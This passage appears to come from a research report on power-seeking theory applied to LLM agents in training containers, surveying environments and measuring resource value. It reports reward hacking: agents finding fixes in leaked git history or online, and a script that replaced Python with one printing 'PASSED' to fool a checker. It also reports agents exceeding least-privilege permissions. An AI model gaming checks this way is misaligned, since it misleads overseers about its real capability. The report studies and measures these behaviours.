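Turner and ofer agreed that if every logged history can get its own score, most scorings favor no particular kind of action. ofer thought this showed a fault in the measure, because adding a log that influences nothing shouldn't change whether the agent has a reason to gain resources. ofer wanted to weight reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them, with simple ones counting for more. Turner answered that reward functions carried over from the original environment ignore the log and so favor the same actions as before.

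The two views seem closer than their long argument suggests. On both, the prediction depends on which differences between histories can affect the reward, and for training tasks we can look that up.

### A transcript scored by its final files

Neither Turner nor ofer applied these arguments to language models with a shell, so applying them to such agents is this report's analysis rather than a published result.

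A language model's input is the transcript of the episode, which contains the instruction, the model's commands and the container's replies. By Turner's rule, the transcript is the state. It is also a log of every action, much like the student's blog. Turner contrasted ofer's log with a security camera in the agent's room. Once the agent is destroyed, its choices no longer affect what the camera records, but the log still continues. A transcript resembles the log in this respect because the training program keeps it outside the container. Unless the program ends the attempt, the transcript continues to record commands after the container crashes.

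If transcripts could be assigned any scores whatsoever, ofer's objection would therefore apply in full. But a checker that tests only the final files gives identical files the same score, however the agent produced them.

For example, suppose the agent's first command either connects the container to the network or crashes it. The agent has nine turns left, with the usual three commands to choose from on each. In a working container, each command prints a different message, but after a crash, every command returns the same error.

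| What the score depends on | Possible results after a crash | Possible results after connecting | Random scorings that make connecting strictly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and replies | 19,683 | 19,683 | 1/2 |
| Replies alone | 1 | 19,683 | All but about 1 in 20,000 |
| Final files | 1 (nothing made) | 4, including nothing made | 3/4, with a tie in the rest |

Turner found the same pattern for an agent that flips pixels in an image. There was no general tendency to keep options open when scores depended on both actions and observations. The tendency was strong when scores depended on observations alone, and moderate when rewards were assigned to states.

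For one container image whose commands always behave the same way, a homomorphism can map each transcript to the container state it produces and the number of turns left. Transcripts that map to the same state and number of turns have the same possible futures and scores. The tree of transcripts therefore reduces to a much smaller graph of container states, to which the theorems can apply.

*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) described extracting the right state from raw observations as an art performed by human designers. A checker settles part of the choice of state in advance by determining which differences affect the score. If a second grader looks for cheating, as Reflection AI's does, the state must also include whether the agent has done anything that grader would count as cheating. These requirements concern only the reward, and the trained model may still come to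 favor some ways of reaching a result over others.

### A chatbot that only produces text

Turner and ofer also argued about a sales chatbot. An episode is one conversation with a customer, and the state is all the text so far. ofer noted that if the chatbot's messages still count after the customer closes the browser window, every state has the same number of continuations and POWER is constant. Turner agreed and concluded that nothing in this setting is useful for most goals.

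ofer thought that instrumental convergence would still appear at a high enough level of capability. The chatbot might manipulate the customer, take control of other computers, and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that ofer had switched from a model of the text to a model of the real world. In the text model, nothing that happens in the world can add to or reduce the strings the agent is able to produce.

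ofer then explained that the state was meant to include the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, where the agent's text simply appears. Turner's answer was that this made no difference as long as the text keeps appearing whatever happens and each sequence of strings leads to its own state. The agent is still just filling one slot after another. If people in the model can switch the agent off, the tree is no longer regular and the conclusion no longer follows.

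ofer and Turner were partly answering different questions. Turner was asking about most rewards, while ofer had a particular one in mind, the customer's payments. A particular reward can favor taking over computers even in an environment where most conceivable rewards don't.

Like the chatbot, a shell agent can always type more, but its earlier commands affect what later ones do. If it deletes the compiler and has no way to replace it, it can't produce some final files for the rest of the episode. A chatbot scored only on its final answer can give any answer at any point, until it runs out of space. Access to a computer therefore gives a language model options that it can gain and lose, which the averaging argument depends on.

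ofer also raised a problem that the two left unresolved: how to write the transition function when the computer that runs the agent is part of the environment and might be off. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys difficulties of this kind. Traditional models treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment, whereas an embedded agent is one more physical system, made of parts that can be modified. Training containers usually come close to the traditional picture. The model runs on other machines, and commands inside the container normally can't reach them.

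### What the agent cannot see

Turner's reply to ofer applies only if what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and on its latest action. The most recent line of terminal output doesn't meet this condition, because a file from the second turn can affect the ninth turn without being visible in between. The full transcript comes closer, but it omits files the agent hasn't read and filter settings it hasn't tested.

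Turner and Tadepalli point out that the real world isn't fully observable either. The counting argument can still apply, because an agent that is unsure of the state can choose among plans, each with its own probability of reaching each outcome. Turner has argued that the theorems apply to any finite set of such gambles.

Partial observation changes how much an option is worth. POWER uses the best value an agent can attain from a state when it knows which state it is in. Suppose half of all containers have an open network, and the agent has time for one approach. Installing a library scores 1 if the network is open and 0 if it's closed. Writing the code by hand scores 0.7 in either case. An agent that can see the network setting scores 1 in open containers and 0.7 in closed ones, so an open network is worth 0.3 to it. An agent that can't see the setting does best to write the code by hand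 every time, which scores 0.7 in every container, so an open network is worth nothing to it.

A quick test lowers the agent's score by 0.02 but restores nearly all the value, with the agent scoring 0.98 in open containers and 0.68 in closed ones. Most shells return an error message within seconds, so I suspect hidden network settings reduce the value of access only slightly in practice.

The agent has to repeat the test in each new episode, though. Hallak and colleagues study hidden contexts that can change with each episode, and they note that the agent loses something every time until it has identified the context. An agent trained on such containers might learn to check the network at the start of each task. Someone reading its commands could mistake this for an attempt to gain access, when the agent may only be checking which kind of container it is in.

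Which containers we should count as the same also depends on what the agent observes. Castro and Panangaden's *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* compares bisimulation with trace equivalence. Two states are trace equivalent if any given sequence of actions produces the same odds of each sequence of observations. The paper shows that how the two notions relate depends on the amount and nature of the partial observability. One container might have a filter that refuses every connection, and another might have no network interface at all. If both return the same errors to every command, the agent can't tell them apart, and as long as the checker can't either, the difference doesn't affect what the agent should do.

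### What happens when the container is discarded

Disposal limits how long a resource can be useful. Consider the whole training run as one long process. When an episode ends in state s, the agent receives its score R(s), and the training program starts a new container without regard to s. The value of ending in s is then

V(s) = R(s) + γW

where W is the average value of a fresh start. W is the same for every final state, so it cancels out when we compare two of them. An open connection at the end of an episode is worth exactly what it contributed to that episode's score. The containers are no longer unconnected, since each one leads to the next, but the agent has no influence over which one comes next or what is in it.

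A resource is therefore worth setting up only if it saves at least as many turns within one episode as it takes to set up. Suppose an agent spends five turns setting up a store of downloaded packages, which saves one turn on each later install. In a task with two installs, the agent loses three turns overall. If the store lasted across a hundred such tasks, the agent would gain 195 turns.

Disposing of a container also differs from shutdown in the theorems. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state that an agent can't leave but can avoid by remaining in other states. A container ends whatever the agent does, and the score depends on its files at that moment, so delaying the end helps only if useful work remains. A crash halfway through an episode is closer to shutdown in the theorems, because it rules out final states that the agent could still have reached.

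The calculation changes if anything the agent does outlasts its container. For example, the agent might write to storage that several containers share or, if it has open network access, leave data on an outside server and fetch it in a later episode. Network access would then connect otherwise separate containers, as well as being useful in the current task.

Even so, training wouldn't necessarily teach the agent to save resources for later. The algorithm that Gandhi and colleagues use credits each attempt with its own score. An attempt that spends three turns leaving a tool for later episodes scores no higher, and it may run out of turns. A later attempt that finds the tool benefits. This kind of training would reinforce looking for useful leftovers but not leaving them. An agent that already cared about its scores in future episodes would have a reason to do both.

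## What published training environments have in common

Documentation can show which rules two containers share, but it can't prove that the containers follow the same transition function. The comparison below covers nine public collections of shell, desktop and website tasks whose software is documented in some detail. SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld are benchmarks that developers commonly use to test the agents they train. The other six are training sets.

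The nine environments are not a random sample, and companies' private environments may differ from them. Reflection AI considered open-source terminal tasks for Beam but found they fell short of its standard. It trained on terminal tasks it had generated or bought from vendors.

### Nine collections

In SWE-bench, the agent submits a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. Whoever runs the agent decides how it gets from the bug report to the patch. SWE-Gym (Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a similar training set of 2,438 Python tasks from real GitHub issues, each with a ready-made environment for running the tests. Reflection AI included SWE-Gym among the candidates for Beam's repository tasks.

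Terminal tasks specify more of the surroundings, because the agent's work is to change the container itself. Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes with an agent program, Terminus, which, according to Gandhi and colleagues, types keystrokes into one terminal session that stays open. The checksum task in the first section comes from their own collection, Endless Terminals.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 4,567 terminal tasks for *SETA*. They started from material such as questions on Stack Overflow and Ask Ubuntu, then had an AI agent rewrite some of the tasks to be harder, easier or about different software. More than a third of the tasks are about system administration. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used no outside material. A language model invented tasks in ten fields, from networking to games, and AI agents turned them into working containers. *LiteCoder-Terminal*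 includes 602 environments for training an agent on its own attempts.

*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is much larger than OSWorld, with 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop applications and 94 mock websites. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues) uses working imitations, mainly of applications that normally require a login, such as a bank or a booking site. Twelve of these imitations were used to train an agent.

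In the table, "left open" means whoever runs the task makes the choice, and "not stated" means the paper doesn't give the information. A dash marks a point outside the comparison.

| Collection | Operating system | Actions | User's rights | Network | Do processes survive between commands? | Time and memory limits | What a reset restores | Where the checker runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
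| SWE-bench and SWE-Gym | Left open in SWE-bench; part of the ready-made environment in SWE-Gym | Left open; the result is a patch | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open | The project as it was before the fix | On a copy of the project with the patch applied |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Set by each task | Keystrokes, with Terminus | Set by each task | Set by each task | Yes, with Terminus | Set by each task | The task's container | In the agent's container |
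| Endless Terminals, Gandhi and colleagues | Not stated | One shell command per turn | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | 16 turns and a five-minute timeout in training; memory not stated | The task's container | In the agent's container |
| SETA, Shen and colleagues | Ubuntu 24.04 in the worked example; Alpine in a few tasks | Six shell tools | Not stated; administrator in a sample run | Not stated; package downloads work in a sample run | Yes, as background sessions | 30 turns, 15 minutes per step; memory not stated | The task's container | Not stated; tests read the container's files |
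| LiteCoder-Terminal, Peng and colleagues | Ubuntu 24.04 | Depends on the agent program | Not stated | Not stated | Depends on the agent program | 30 to 60 minutes, 1 to 4 processors, 2 to 8 GB | The task's container | Not stated; tests read files in `/app` |
| OSWorld | Mainly Ubuntu | Mouse and keyboard | Ordinary user with the administrator password | Open; some tasks use live websites | Yes | 15 steps in the original tests | The whole virtual machine | Outside the virtual machine |
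| CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues | Virtual machines for desktop software | Mouse and keyboard, as tool calls | No login on mock websites | Mock websites replace live ones | Applications keep their state within a session | A fixed number of steps per task | The session's state | A script reads the final state |
| Echoverse, Pandya and colleagues | Not part of the state | Browser actions | Those the application grants | Imitations replace live websites | No shell; saved changes stay in the database | — | The application's database | On the database, outside the browser |

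### Files and processes in a shell

The terminal collections are most alike in how they handle files and processes. `mkdir results` makes a folder, `rm` deletes a file for the rest of the attempt, and `kill` stops a running program. Gandhi and colleagues don't name an operating system, but they used Apptainer for their experiments, and that container software runs on Linux. The other collections use Ubuntu and Alpine containers, which also run on Linux. Linux sets these basic rules, so task designers would have to make a deliberate effort to change them.

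Designers vary which files exist and where. Peng and colleagues put every input and output under one folder, `/app`, while the worked example from Shen and colleagues uses `/home/ubuntu/project`. An agent that learned to look in `/app` would find nothing there in the second container. But listing a folder works the same way in both, so an agent that looks around first could find the files in either.

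Reflection AI cites measurements from another container system, DSec, where running containers read only 4.2% to 13.3% of the data in their images. A state abstraction could therefore leave out most of a container's files without changing what happens in a typical attempt, although the files that matter will differ from task to task.

Processes follow the same rules too. A web server can keep running in SETA or in Endless Terminals, though the agent needs different commands to manage it in each. If a command in SETA runs past its time limit, the software turns it into a background session, which the agent can check, send text to or stop.

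The same command can have the same effect in two collections but show the agent different output. SETA's tools cut any output longer than 1,000 characters to its first and last 500 and save the rest in a file inside the container, whereas another collection's tools could print all of it. This difference affects what the agent knows and therefore what it should do next.

Different agent programs can also use different action formats in the same container. Peng and colleagues recorded 11,255 attempts that looked successful for imitation learning, 86.6% of them with Terminus and the rest with OpenHands and Claude Code. Whether tasks share actions therefore depends partly on how developers set up the agent. They can, for example, give it the same shell tool in every container.

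### Rights, packages and the network

The agreement weakens when a command depends on more than files and processes. One SETA task requires an agent to install and configure the web server Nginx. Shen and colleagues gave this task to an agent trained on SETA and to two versions of the model they had started from. All three first tried `sudo apt install nginx`, where `sudo` asks for administrator rights, and got the error "command not found".

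The container had no `sudo` program, and the agent didn't need one because it already had administrator rights. The trained agent removed `sudo` from its command and installed Nginx on its next turn. One of the untrained versions tried to use `sudo` to install `sudo`. The original command would have been correct on an OSWorld desktop, where the agent is an ordinary user. The two machines can share an action called "install Nginx" only if the state records the user's rights and the mapping translates the command.

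SETA's rewritten tasks contain more such translations. Three system-administration tasks were moved from Ubuntu to Alpine, a smaller version of Linux with its own package command. Five rewrites replaced the `apt` package system with `dnf` or `rpm`, and five changed the program that starts and stops services. Ravindran and Barto's MDP homomorphisms allow for such renaming, but an agent still has to learn the new names, and a mathematical correspondence doesn't guarantee that it will.

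Network access is poorly documented. Neither Gandhi and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues say whether the agent can reach the internet. The recorded attempts in LiteCoder-Terminal include `apt`, `pip` and `curl`, which can download files, but an agent can type these commands even in a container with no connection. SETA provides better evidence because Nginx was installed in the sample run, so that container could reach some source of packages.

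In both SETA and LiteCoder-Terminal, the script that runs the tests can download the testing software, so the machine running them needs a source of packages at that point. If that machine is the agent's own container, some kind of connection is probably also open during the attempt, unless the designers switch it on only for the tests.

Two programs in one of Beam's containers can get different results from the same server, so even "open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe these containers. Reflection AI inspects encrypted traffic, which requires each program to trust a certificate that the company has installed. Common package managers trust it, but a program with its own list of trusted certificates needs extra set-up, and one that accepts only a particular certificate can't connect at all.

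The isolation software can also affect how tasks run. Reflection AI at first ran all its containers under gVisor, which handles a container's requests to the operating system. Some of the more complex tasks ran into missing Linux features and "subtle behavioral bugs", so the company moved them to small virtual machines, which behave more like ordinary Linux. The two systems presumably give the same result for most commands, but the bugs show that environments with the same shell can still behave differently.

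### Limits, resets and checkers

A command that takes ten minutes could finish in a LiteCoder-Terminal task but would exceed the timeout in Endless Terminals. Installing a library, the first section's example, could fail for similar reasons, since a large library may take too long to download or need more memory than the container has. Time and memory therefore belong in the state whenever a task comes close to using them up. Memory limits can also change scores, as the next section discusses.

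An agent can also lose reward before it runs out of time. In Beam's training, Reflection AI subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the agent's output, so an unnecessary command lowers the reward, which it may not do in Endless Terminals. The company discards attempts that run past their deadline instead of counting them as failures, so the agent learns nothing from them.

All the collections restore a known starting point, but they restore different things. OSWorld restores a complete machine, including its programs and settings. CUA-Gym's mock websites keep a separate state for each session, so many copies of an agent can use one server without seeing each other's changes. In Echoverse, restoring the database is enough, because Pandya and colleagues define the state as its contents.

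Where the checker runs determines which of the agent's changes can count. In Endless Terminals, the tests run inside the agent's container, so they can detect an installed library or a server that is still running. In the Nginx task, a running server is part of the goal. In SWE-bench, the checker receives only the patch, so a library the agent installed may have helped it find the bug but is gone before the tests begin.

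Reflection AI found that checkers inside the agent's container were generally not robust against cheating, and later gave the agent and checker separate environments for terminal tasks too. For a running server to count toward passing a task, the designer then has to make it visible from outside the agent's environment or preserve it for the checker.

Some Beam tasks also run services that the agent may use but should not modify in containers separate from its own. To get data from a database in another container, the agent has to send a request. If the database were on its own machine, the agent might be able to edit the files directly. Administrator rights in one container don't extend to the others.

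### Screens, mice and keyboards

As early as 2016, OpenAI's Universe platform used one interface for more than a thousand environments, including games and websites. An agent received the pixels on a screen and sent back mouse movements and key presses, as a person using a remote computer would. All the tasks shared these actions, but the same action could have different effects in different tasks. The up arrow, for example, might accelerate a car in one game and do nothing in another.

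In desktop and web training, the same input can also have different effects depending on the context. Ctrl+S saves the document in a word processor, while in a browser it usually offers to save a copy of the page. A click at one position might send an email or delete it, depending on the application and what is under the pointer. Treating these clicks as the same action would make the transition function look random unless the state included the open application, the window's layout and the application's data.

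It is more useful to group actions by their role, such as opening a menu or filling in a form, because many applications share conventions at this level. During training on CUA-Gym, an agent began to send several actions in one turn, such as clicking File, then Export, then PDF. Wang and colleagues found that it combined predictable sequences, such as those in menus and forms, but not actions whose results depended on a network response or on a dialog it had to read first. The agent appears to have learned something about which steps are predictable, but exporting a drawing and exporting a spreadsheet are still different transitions.

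The desktop adds a few features that many applications share, such as the file system and the clipboard. An agent can save an image in one program and open it in another, and 38% of CUA-Gym's tasks involve more than one application. A saved file is a better candidate for a shared state feature than a button, because it can affect programs other than the one that made it.

### What a mock website reproduces

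Training on live websites is awkward because an agent's mistakes would affect real accounts and developers can't reset the sites between attempts. Developers therefore build imitations, which can copy a site's appearance without copying its rules. On an imitation booking site, clicking "Reserve" might bring up a confirmation page without saving the booking, which would then be missing from the user's list of trips.

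Pandya and colleagues call an environment deep if it supports every workflow its tasks require and those workflows change the database in ways a checker can test. A sent message has to appear for its recipient, and a canceled meeting has to disappear from both people's calendars. The environment can omit features that no task needs. By this standard, a booking site that can't record the number of guests is shallow, even if it has many pages. In their experiments, training on shallow imitations made an agent less accurate on live sites than it was before training.

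Echoverse's definition of an environment closely resembles the one in the theorems. The database is the state, the application's program supplies the transition function, and the screen is only what the agent observes. How similar two sites look therefore doesn't determine whether they have the same transition function.

Tasks within a single mock application can share exactly the same state space. Wang and colleagues describe an email site that starts with an empty inbox in one task, messages about a project deadline in another and a large backlog in a third. The designers keep the same program and change only the starting data and the reward. CUA-Gym averages about 290 tasks per environment, so it comes much closer than a typical set of containers to having many reward functions in one environment.

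The starting data still limit which states an agent can reach. If no new mail arrives, an agent with an empty inbox can't produce the backlog in another task. The two tasks share a transition function but may have no reachable state in common. General features of their states, such as whether a message has a label, can still follow the same rules.

Imitations also leave things out. Wang and colleagues say their mock websites lack logins, connections to other companies' services, network delays, request limits and rare server failures. An agent trained on these sites could learn how folders and labels work, but not what happens when an account loses access or a site starts refusing requests. Some of these omissions involve the kinds of access that might act as resources on a real site.

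### How far one shell and one format have spread

Reflection AI's Beam report describes a single tool for running shell commands that covers work in software engineering, system administration, scientific computing, machine learning and cybersecurity. The company also gave the agent a shell in some competitive programming tasks so that it could test its code before submitting it.

The Harbor task format has spread even further. SETA and LiteCoder-Terminal use it, and Gandhi and colleagues converted about 2,500 of their 3,255 tasks to it. Reflection AI uses it beyond terminal tasks, for office work and general tool use. In an office task, the folder might hold source documents and a request for a spreadsheet, and a language model, rather than a test script, might check the result against a list of criteria.

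Harbor standardizes how a developer stores, starts and scores a task, but lets the designer decide what the actions do. In Beam's tool-use tasks, for example, agents had access to 1,107 different tools in total, and an average of about 62 per task.

Sharing software saves money as well as effort. Reflection AI builds its images on common layers that contain the operating system and programming tools, and gives the same base images to its vendors. Machines can then keep those layers ready instead of fetching them for every task. Containers built this way will respond to many commands in the same way because they contain the same programs. They differ in the upper layers, which hold each task's own code and data.

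Reflection AI's web search tasks have no such common base. Instead of a shell, the agent gets one tool that searches and another that fetches a page as text. The company blocks pages that would give away the answer, partly by checking each page for the task's question and answer. The same address could therefore open in one task and fail in another. To predict what the fetching tool does, a description of these tasks would have to include which pages each task blocks.

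### Where the rules match

In terminal environments, file and process commands come close to meeting the condition that the same action has the same effect in matching states. Commands that install software or contact a server can meet it only if the state also includes the user's permissions, the Linux version, the network rules, and the remaining time and memory. Whole tasks still don't match, because their rewards depend on files and programs that other tasks lack.

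Repository tasks often use the same shell as terminal tasks, but different outcomes count. Installing a library can be a result in a terminal task, whereas in SWE-bench it can only be a step toward a better patch. One model of installing a library could serve both if it represented the library as useful during the attempt and left open whether it counts at the end.

Desktop tasks that start from the same virtual machine share its rules for files, windows and programs. Mouse and keyboard actions are the same across applications, but their effects often differ. Web tasks have the most in common when they use the same application. Tasks in different web applications share little beyond browser functions, such as scrolling or going back, and common conventions for forms and menus.

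A desktop with a terminal window connects two of the families. Typing a command there takes several mouse and keyboard actions, but once the agent presses Enter, the command follows the shell's rules. Ravindran and Barto's framework can treat such a sequence as one longer action. An Echoverse agent has no equivalent sequence, because its browser actions cannot start a process or install a library on the machine behind the site.

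Network access doesn't carry over simply to the web family either. In a container, an agent may be able to work without a connection or gain one. An agent on a mock website needs a connection to the site to do anything, and if that connection is fixed, the agent can't pursue it as a resource within the task. Calling both "network access" would group states in which different actions are possible.

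Even for terminal tasks, most published descriptions don't establish whether the agent can reach the internet, and none shows that an agent starting without a connection could obtain one. The tasks in Endless Terminals, SETA and LiteCoder-Terminal are public, so anyone could settle much of this by running the same few commands in a sample of containers from each.

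## How much files, network access and processes are worth across tasks

An agent has a reason to pursue a shared feature, such as an open network, only if having it helps. In the averaging argument, that benefit is calculated over random scorings. For real tasks, researchers can measure it by giving an agent more or less of the feature and comparing its scores.

A feature of the environment counts as a resource here if it passes three tests:

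1. The agent can change it. Some available action has to gain it, lose it or use it up.
2. It lasts long enough for the agent to use it. In a disposable container, that means at most until the end of the episode.
3. It raises the attainable score on many tasks. The comparison is between the best possible score with the feature and the best possible score without it. Experiments only measure what particular agents score, which may be lower in both cases.

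| Candidate | Where it helps | Where it is useless | Where seeking it costs time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable and writable files | Computing a file's checksum and saving it | Reserving a room on a booking website | Reading a whole project when the bug report names the faulty line |
| Network access | Summarizing a video that exists only online | Computing the checksum of a local file | Retrying a blocked download when a few lines of code would do the job |
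| Running processes | Setting up a web server that the checker will contact | Correcting a spelling mistake in a manual | Running an hour of tests after a one-line change |
| Memory and computing time | Compiling a large program | Renaming a file | Stopping other programs to free memory that the task doesn't need |
| Credentials and privileges | Changing an order in a shop's administration panel | Looking up a price on the shop's public page | Trying to install `sudo` in a container where the agent is already the administrator |

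Each candidate is useless for some tasks, so the third test comes down to how many tasks it helps with and by how much.

### Files, and the fixes left in SWE-bench

Files pass the first two tests in almost any container. According to *Quine* (2026), a design for running agents as ordinary processes, a program's working memory disappears when the program ends, environment variables (settings that a program hands on to the programs it starts) can last longer, and files outlast both. For example, mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent program, runs every command separately instead of keeping one shell session open. A variable that the agent sets in one command is therefore gone by the next, but a file it wrote is still there.

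How much a file helps depends on what is in it. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a test of building software from a user's requirements, compared an agent that had example cases in its workspace with one that had to ask for the same content. The first agent could run its files as tests, while the second had to piece the cases together from answers. The paper concludes that an agent that can check its work may write a more correct program, even if it learns no more about what the user wanted.

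Some SWE-bench containers held a much more valuable file by mistake. Each task's project comes with its git history, a record of every saved change. In 2025, people found that some of these histories continued past the task's starting point and included the fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the same leak later turned up in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor.

Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, explain how agents can find fixes in a project's Git history. The task's designers set the project's files back to an earlier date, but unless they also clean the history, it contains everything up to the day they copied the project. An agent can search it with `git log --all` and print the fix with `git show`. At Poolside, the AI company where they work, a model improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend during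 reinforcement learning, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Staff found that the model had been reading the fixes.

The leaked history shows how containers with very different code can share something useful. The same two commands had the same effect in many projects, and the result could turn a failure into a pass. This advantage was also easy to remove. SWE-bench's maintainers have since taken later changes out of the histories, and an agent that searches a cleaned history wastes a turn or two.

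Write access can also be worth a lot if the checker runs in the agent's container. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that changed none of a project's code but replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED", and the original checker gave it full marks. They now apply the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project and test that copy. The agent still has the same write access, but replacing the Python program no longer raises its score.

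### Network access

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an experiment at the coding-tool company Cursor that blocked agents' access to published fixes by removing the projects' history and limiting network access to an approved list of sites for downloading packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

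The network probably accounts for most of the loss for Opus 4.8. Another model reviewed 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts and classified 57% as having found the fix on the web and 9% as having found it in the project's history.

Opus 4.8 also looked up many answers it didn't need. It retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, which corresponds to about 55 points of its score, but closing the two routes lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those problems itself. Dan and colleagues found something similar with another leading model, which had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Looking up an answer is quick and doesn't lower the score, so these agents had little reason to find out first whether they needed it.

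Other models look up published fixes too. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that DeepSeek and Qwen models did so in 71% of attempts in early runs with web access. Liu and Han discarded those runs and closed the network for the rest of the study. *GameLogicBench* (2026) measured the effect on scores by running the same agents on the same video-game code with the network open and closed. Four of the five agents retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher with the network open.

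These gains count under the third test, because the checker rewards a copied fix as much as an original one. But they exist only where someone has already published the answer. The network seems to be worth much less for other purposes, at least in repository tasks. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, ran its agents offline. Its reviewers went through 683 attempts at the items no agent had managed, where a missing connection should matter most. The network block stopped a request in 73 attempts, but in only 10 of them (1.5% of the 683) was the agent looking for information that a correct answer required. In most of the others, it was trying to install packages or run optional checks.

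The strongest agents have even less room to improve. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in Dan and colleagues' revised benchmark with the network closed to everything except the model itself, so wider network access could add at most 0.6 percentage points to its score. The weakest model they tested, Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%, so it might gain more. A resource can become less valuable as agents improve because they stop needing it.

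Repository tasks may show unusually little of the value of network access. *BeyondSWE* (2026) points out that most tests of this kind assume the project itself contains the main information needed to solve the problem. Some other tasks can't start without a connection. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to download a YouTube video and work out the moves in a game from it.

More access doesn't always help in online work, either. *EverydayBench* (2026) gave one agent 25 everyday digital tasks, first with web search alone and then with control of a browser. The agent used the browser to sort and filter pages and change site settings, but it passed 32.0% of the tasks in both setups. With so few tasks, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

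In nearly all these studies, the experimenters opened or closed the network and the agent could not change it. The studies show how valuable a connection is, but network access passes the first test only in containers where the agent can gain or lose a connection by running a command.

### Running processes

Running processes are often part of the goal in terminal tasks, as in the Nginx task. Epoch AI lists running processes and the file system among the things a model has to understand to do well on Terminal-Bench.

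In repository tasks, a process is usually only a means of checking the code, and it is worth surprisingly little. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 200 bugs from SWE-bench. In one condition, the agents could run anything. In another, they were told not to run the project's tests or scripts, and the software those tests depend on was missing.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 64% of the bugs with free use of tests and 63% without. For the two commercial agents together, the difference was 1.25 points, which could be due to chance. Claude Code took about half as long without tests. A third agent, built on an older open model, fixed 10% either way.

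Lin and colleagues also looked into why the tests helped so little. Between 54% and 66% of the commercial agents' cases took a single edit. In 81% to 100% of these agents' failures, depending on the agent and task set, the code had passed the tests they chose to run, so the agents couldn't tell from the results that the code was wrong. Yet agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task across 7,745 public records. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a separate study by Chen and colleagues in which prompting agents to write more or fewer tests changed results by at most 2.6 points.

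Keeping a session alive between commands seems to matter little for these tasks as well. mini-SWE-agent has no lasting shell session and only one tool, but Liu and Han found that its average score across four models was within 0.2 points of Claude Code's. The two programs differ in many other ways, so this isn't a clean test of persistence. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) varied persistence more directly, by keeping or clearing a Python program's variables after each turn. It warns that its comparison combines this change with a difference in instructions.

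*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested state that lasted even longer, from one task to the next, with five agents doing a series of research tasks. All five made faster progress when their state persisted, mostly because they reached a first working solution sooner. Their final results weren't consistently better. So the benefit of a lasting resource can be that it saves time, which matters to an agent only if its reward depends on speed or it is about to run out of time.

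### Memory and computing time

The most careful measurement of a single resource comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of these amounts to no limit. Under strict enforcement, the system stopped a container the moment it exceeded its allowance.

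Removing the limits raised the score by 6 points, equivalent to about five of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The improvement didn't come evenly:

| Limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | (starting point) |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points above the starting point |

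Tripling the allowance prevented many crashes, but most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Raising it further increased the score by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6. Anthropic's explanation is that the agent could now use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large libraries or running heavy test suites. The gains were especially clear on a few tasks, including one that involves compiling a large program.

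The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench. The score rose by 1.54 points with five times the usual memory, measured over 227 problems with 10 attempts each. Anthropic found that other Claude models also did better with more resources, though by varying amounts.

Extra memory passes the third test for some terminal tasks and barely passes it for repository tasks. It does worse on the first test because no command would raise the memory limit, although the agent could use up its allowance or free some of it by stopping programs. As with the open and closed filters discussed earlier, a container with a high limit may have more POWER than one with a low limit, but the difference doesn't give the agent anything to pursue.

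Installing software can backfire when memory is short. In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science libraries, which works if the container has plenty of memory. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other AI models succeed by writing the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. An agent that installs everything first would do well or badly depending on a memory limit it may not know about.

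Designers can also set limits high enough not to affect the results. The Terminal-Bench team did this for version 4.0, following Anthropic's method. Every task now has eight hours, and the leading models rarely or never run out of time. Extra hours or memory are worth almost nothing to them on these tasks, although both would be valuable under tighter limits.

### Credentials and privileges

A password or administrator right can open a whole part of a system and usually lasts for the rest of the episode, but it only helps with tasks that need what it opens. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) defined a set of permissions sufficient to complete each task and counted how often a small model exceeded them. Further training reduced these events by 6.99 percentage points on a set of 400 tasks while the model kept its earlier abilities,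 so at least some of the extra authority had not been helping it.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, studied a login as a possible case of power-seeking. They measured how much an agent's actions influence what happens later, rather than how much they raise its score. This quantity is called empowerment, and their version of it is

empowerment = the average of log₂ [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ]

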